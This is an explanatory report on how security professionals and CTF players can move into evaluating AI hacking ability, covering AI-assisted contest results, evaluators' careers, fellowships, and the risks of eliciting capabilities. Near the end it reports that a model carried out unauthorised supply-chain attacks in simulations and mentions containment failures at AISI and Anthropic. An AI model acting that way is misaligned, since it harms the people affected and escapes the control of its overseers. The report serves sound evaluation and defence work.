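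By 2026, scores no longer separated the top teams at some contests. The top 50 teams at picoCTF 2026 solved every challenge and tied, whereas 1,500 points had separated first place from fiftieth in 2025. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five. Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools people used, but they found AI a more plausible explanation than easier challenges, leaked answers or a stronger field. At BSides San Francisco, 16 teams solved everything. Include Security's player, who had come fifth there playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

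Hack The Box's larger comparison, published in March 2026, used a three-day contest from November 2025. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, and that all of them faced the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box explains that people supervised the agents, so the comparison was between people with AI and people without it.

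*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, though the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box cautions that its findings do not show that AI caused teams to do better (Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*). The models are also a year old now. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, so a high placing often reflects the work of both people and software.

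*The CTF scene is dead*, an essay of 1 May 2026, argues that this has made contest results much less useful to employers. The author began competing in 2021 and regularly finished in the top ten of prestigious contests with an international team until the end of 2025. The author thinks open online contests now reward whoever can afford to run the most agents for the longest, and that recruiting by CTF performance is "becoming less meaningful". The results are also a poor measure of skill with AI, because anyone can download the software for running the agents. The author concedes that the hardest finals still contain challenges AI can't solve. But teams reach those finals through easier qualifiers, and if agents can solve these, fewer of the best players will get through.

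Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) replied on 20 May that contests still teach people to work under pressure and to recognise when an AI's answer is wrong. At a contest for British financial firms in April, the top two teams solved 74 of 76 challenges. The winners were a pair who combined machine-learning expertise with senior penetration-testing experience and ran several agents at once. Hack The Box has an obvious commercial interest in the argument. It also cited the models' limited progress on Cooling Tower, a Hack The Box range that AISI had used. That evidence soon went out of date, since AISI reported the same month that a newer Mythos Preview had finished the range.

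Kearns and colleagues, whose university also runs a contest, think contests will matter more for teaching than for ranking. Their data give some reason for caution about teaching too. Of the people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their position relative to the field, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. The later group was larger and probably less specialised, and the whole field had improved, so reliance on AI is only one possible explanation. The essay's author also thinks beginners can learn from hacking challenges, and recommends practice platforms, including Hack The Box's, where there is less reason to cheat.

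Judging a good CTF result therefore requires knowing its date and context. A high placing from 2023 is better evidence of unaided skill than the same placing in an open online contest in 2026. An employer can still ask how the candidate solved a particular challenge and why other approaches failed. Kearns and colleagues recommend assessing students through this kind of explanation, and AISI's engineering interviews have included a review of the candidate's take-home test.

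Designing challenges is much closer to evaluation than solving them is. Include Security observes that contest authors now have to anticipate what the next model will be able to do, and AISI has the same problem with its ranges. A challenge that depends on guesswork can defeat an agent, but players dislike guesswork, and an evaluator would learn very little from it about a model's ability. A better portfolio piece is a challenge that agents fail for a reason the designer can explain from the transcripts, along with proof that a person has solved it by the intended route.

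## How do people make the move, and is the advice sound?

Few evaluators have described publicly how they got their jobs. The two hackers whose moves to Anthropic and AISI are best documented both did research on machine learning or AI agents first. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career review, instead tells people with security experience to start applying straight away. This advice is reasonable for AISI when it is hiring, but weaker for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

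### Careers on the public record

Before joining Anthropic, Keane Lucas was a cyberspace operations officer in the US Air Force, according to *Keane Lucas*, his speaker profile on InfoconDB. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he applied machine learning to malware detection. He now works on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testing Claude's hacking ability. Fortune's *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025) reports that he presented Claude's performance at DEF CON, the largest hacker convention, that August. His doctorate gave him research experience, but not the experience with AI agents that Anthropic's 2026 job advert asks for.

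The researcher known as Reworr has played CTFs since 2016, at one time for a team in the world's top 30, and worked in penetration testing and web security from 2021 to 2024. Reworr moved into AI safety through a 2024 fellowship at Apart Research, which helps newcomers do research in the field. There, Reworr led a project that put deliberately vulnerable servers online to detect AI agents trying to break in.

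From 2024 to 2026, Reworr evaluated models' hacking ability at Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. In one project, GPT-5 came 25th in an elite CTF, ahead of 93% of human teams. Reworr also re-examined a study of persuasion as a way to make models break their rules. A confounding variable, rather than persuasion, explained the study's results, and most of the techniques didn't work in controlled experiments. This kind of checking is closer to an evaluator's daily work than winning a CTF.

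In 2026 Reworr joined AISI's Red Team through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors. The fellowship is not a staff job in CAST, and the Red Team works on safeguards (AISI, 2025). Reworr did hacking evaluations at Palisade, so even this career doesn't document a route from CTFs into CAST.

Dave Aitel, a prominent hacker, moved to an AI company, but his documented work there is on a security product rather than capability evaluation. He was a computer scientist at the US National Security Agency (NSA), founded and led the security firm Immunity, and joined OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists him as a contributor to Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws, checks whether an attacker could exploit them and proposes patches. OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security in March 2026. In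 its developers' tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of code repositories, but those tests measured how well the product worked for defenders, not whether a model was too dangerous to release.

Adam Beaumont took a different route, joining AISI as interim director in 2025 after serving as GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In 2026 he returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser on AI, replaced him, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. Beaumont's moves show close ties between the leaders of the two organisations, but they don't show that a GCHQ hacker can move into a testing job.

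The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have publicly named any hands-on evaluator who came from GCHQ or the NCSC. In its engineering advert, it mentions colleagues from Meta, Amazon, Palantir, the trading firm Jane Street and DSTL, the government's defence research laboratory. The lack of named GCHQ recruits is weak evidence against a GCHQ route, since people who have worked in intelligence often keep a low public profile.

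These career histories also leave out everyone who tried to make the move and failed. Similarly, the success rates that fellowships publish leave out rejected applicants. Anthropic publishes a figure for full-time offers, and MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Both figures cover only people the programmes had already accepted, so an applicant can't use them to estimate the chance of getting in.

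### Is "apply now" good advice?

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, thinks security skill is harder to acquire than knowledge of AI. Thinking like an attacker takes time and practice, whereas most of the AI knowledge these jobs need is conceptual, and people can learn it on their own or on the job. Leaders in AI safety also tend to know AI well but have little hands-on security experience. 80,000 Hours therefore advises experienced security people to start applying now, even if they also want to take a course or build contacts.

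The argument is plausible, but the review covers the whole of AI security, and much of that is defence, such as protecting models from theft, stopping AI agents from escaping control, and checking that companies and countries keep to agreements. The review says shortages are worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. It doesn't list hacking evaluations separately, but it counts testing a new model's cyber risks before release as one part of verification. The other parts, which involve tracking advanced chips and checking what developers have trained, need cryptography and hardware skills that most penetration testers don't have, so a shortage of people for that work doesn't mean that CAST is short of hackers.

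The review adds that people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning are also rare. Anthropic's 2026 advert described someone close to this, but such a person already has the AI knowledge that the review says most applicants can pick up later.

The advice fits AISI's criteria best, since its engineers needed no background in machine learning. It partly fits OpenAI's, since a security specialist there needed only working knowledge of model evaluation. It fits the Frontier Red Team's least well, because the team wanted a record of research on agents, which a penetration tester can't build between the application and the interview. Anthropic's safeguards team is a better prospect for a penetration tester, because it treated familiarity with language models as a bonus.

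Applicants to CAST also need a vacancy. When AISI has none, as in late November 2026, they can only send an expression of interest and wait. An experienced tester who can write Python loses little by doing that, but resigning from a job first would be rash.

Some people have found the move much harder than the review suggests. Thirteen professionals from fields including technology, policy and law, with an average of 15 years' experience, told interviewers that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. In a later round of interviews, people described long hiring processes, little feedback and recruiters who struggled to judge experience from outside the field. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. One organisation received 670 applications for a single position.

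These accounts are a useful warning about slow hiring, but they aren't specifically about hackers. Many interviewees came from professions where ability is harder to prove with a practical test. People with frustrating experiences may also have been more willing to be interviewed.

Harriet Farlow founded Mileva Security Labs, an AI security company, in 2023 and had difficulty finding customers. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she recalls telling people to care about something they had never heard of when "the only evidence for this was classified". Businesses began to pay attention about two and a half years later. Her experience shows the risk of starting a company before there is a market, which is a different problem from getting hired as an evaluator.

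### What to do before a job opens

Publishing a small evaluation is probably the easiest way for a hacker to show the skills that a security career doesn't teach. AISI offers Inspect, a free, open-source Python framework for this. The user supplies a set of tasks, a solver (the prompts and scaffold the model works with) and a scorer that grades the result. Inspect can run the model's commands in an isolated sandbox, and it keeps a transcript of each run.

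A manageable project might test two models on one original challenge, with 20 runs each and the same token budget. The researcher could then repeat the test with only the scaffold changed, to measure how much elicitation matters. The write-up should include the uncertainty in each success rate, the reasons runs failed and the rule for discarding invalid runs. AISI pays an average of about $10 per run for much longer runs, so 40 runs of a small task should cost well under $400. AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

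Public models may refuse to hack, a problem that outsiders face but AISI often avoids. Outsiders should count refusals separately from failed attempts, or use a model with downloadable weights that refuses less often. They should also keep the solution private and the sandbox disconnected from the internet. A project like this demonstrates skill in Python, challenge design and careful measurement, but not the ability to keep a large cyber range running or brief a minister.

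A fellowship adds supervision and a reference from someone in the field. Anthropic named Lucas as a potential mentor for its 2026 security fellows, and says more than 80% of fellows in earlier groups produced papers. Fellows mostly work with open models and with commercial models through public access, so they get little practice with unreleased models. The next group should start in January 2027, according to a careers notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026). Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous machine-learning experience.

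MATS has a Systems Security track, but hackers should check its individual projects before choosing it. The projects listed in MATS's *Systems Security* include verifying international agreements, protecting model weights from hostile states and keeping AI agents contained. The Empirical track may suit someone who wants to measure what models can do, though applicants to it may have to take a three-to-five-hour coding test.

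Short courses and events require less time. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) advertised a four-week course in London, with an optional project in the last week. The organisers planned a seven-day version in Singapore for April 2026. It covered attacks on models, sandbox design and protecting weights, but had no session on measuring hacking ability. None of the main employers asks for such a course, but attending one shows interest and some knowledge of AI, and the material on sandboxes is useful after the containment failures of 2026.

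The AI Security Forum holds events where applicants can meet people in the field. About 200 people were expected at its 2025 Las Vegas event, held alongside DEF CON, and cyber-capability evaluation was one of the main themes. The forum says its first Washington event, also in 2025, drew about 150 people from organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI and US government departments. Attending may help an applicant learn what a team needs before it advertises a job, but it isn't evidence of skill.

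| Route | Dates | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2027 | Applications open 17 December 2026; runs 1 June to 20 August | Written answers, two references and a reasoning test, then stages that vary by track | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, free housing and food |
| Anthropic AI Security Fellows | Next group expected January 2027 | Strong Python; the 2026 groups also needed the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | In 2026, $3,850 or £2,310 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing |
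| AI Security Bootcamp, London | 4–29 August 2025 | Application; 20 places | Help with travel, accommodation and visas |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | 20–26 April 2026 | At least five years' hands-on security experience; 10–12 places | Free course and accommodation |
| AI Security Forum, Las Vegas | 7 August 2025 | Application | Not stated |
| AI Security Forum, Washington | 18 June 2026 | Registration of interest | Not stated |

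### Government or company?

Government evaluators are more independent, because they don't work for the companies whose models they judge. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP), pointed out that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, according to IGP's summary of the Fortune article (2025). Heaton describes the Frontier Red Team as part of both the policy and research organisations at Anthropic. That may give its members some distance from the people who train the models, but they all have the same employer. AISI also faces some pressure, because it relies on companies' cooperation to see their models early.

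Company evaluators have deeper access to fewer models, and they can ask colleagues how a model was made. AISI's staff can compare unreleased models from rival companies, but may have only a few days with each. Their findings reach more officials, because AISI informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments.

The difference in freedom to publish is smaller. Fortune describes the Frontier Red Team as unique among AI companies in being tasked with both evaluating models and publicising the findings widely. It adds that this work improves Anthropic's reputation for safety. AISI keeps much of its research private, but it publishes some results that a developer might not welcome. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI and Anthropic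 have both published accounts of their own containment failures, but in both places the employer decides what is published.

AISI is the better choice for someone who wants to judge the companies from outside. Someone who wants to influence a model before its release may have more effect inside the company, because AISI can't block a release. The Alan Turing Institute has a team for people more interested in attack methods than in scoring models. The team runs controlled experiments on new AI-enabled techniques and briefs government partners.

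### Does drawing out hacking ability make it worse?

One objection to this career is that evaluators may help create the danger they measure. Heaton wrote that the Frontier Red Team needed people to build agent frameworks that "squeeze the best possible performance from models". A framework that improves a model's test score could also help a criminal. The network-attack toolkit that Anthropic described is an example. Evaluators also write difficult hacking tasks that a computer can grade, and a developer could use those tasks to train a model to hack better.

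The usual reply is that attackers will look for these methods anyway, so defenders should find them first. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, from Anthropic, describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Claude greatly reduced the time this took. Defenders can use such exercises to find and fix weaknesses before an attack.

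The case of Mythos Preview partly supports the reply. In April 2026 Anthropic held the model back from general release because of the cyber risk and let a small group of partners use it to find and fix flaws. 80,000 Hours reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole of the previous year. Defenders got a head start because Anthropic knew what the model could do before general release and limited access accordingly.

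The reply justifies testing a model better than it justifies publishing the tools used to test it. Publishing a score warns defenders without giving attackers much they can use, but a working scaffold helps anyone who downloads it, and attackers may use it before defenders patch their systems. The reply also doesn't address the risk that developers will train on the tests. Evaluators can reduce both risks by keeping their strongest scaffolds private and getting developers to agree not to train on the tasks. Someone building a portfolio can take a similar precaution by using an invented target with a planted flaw and leaving out working exploits for real software.
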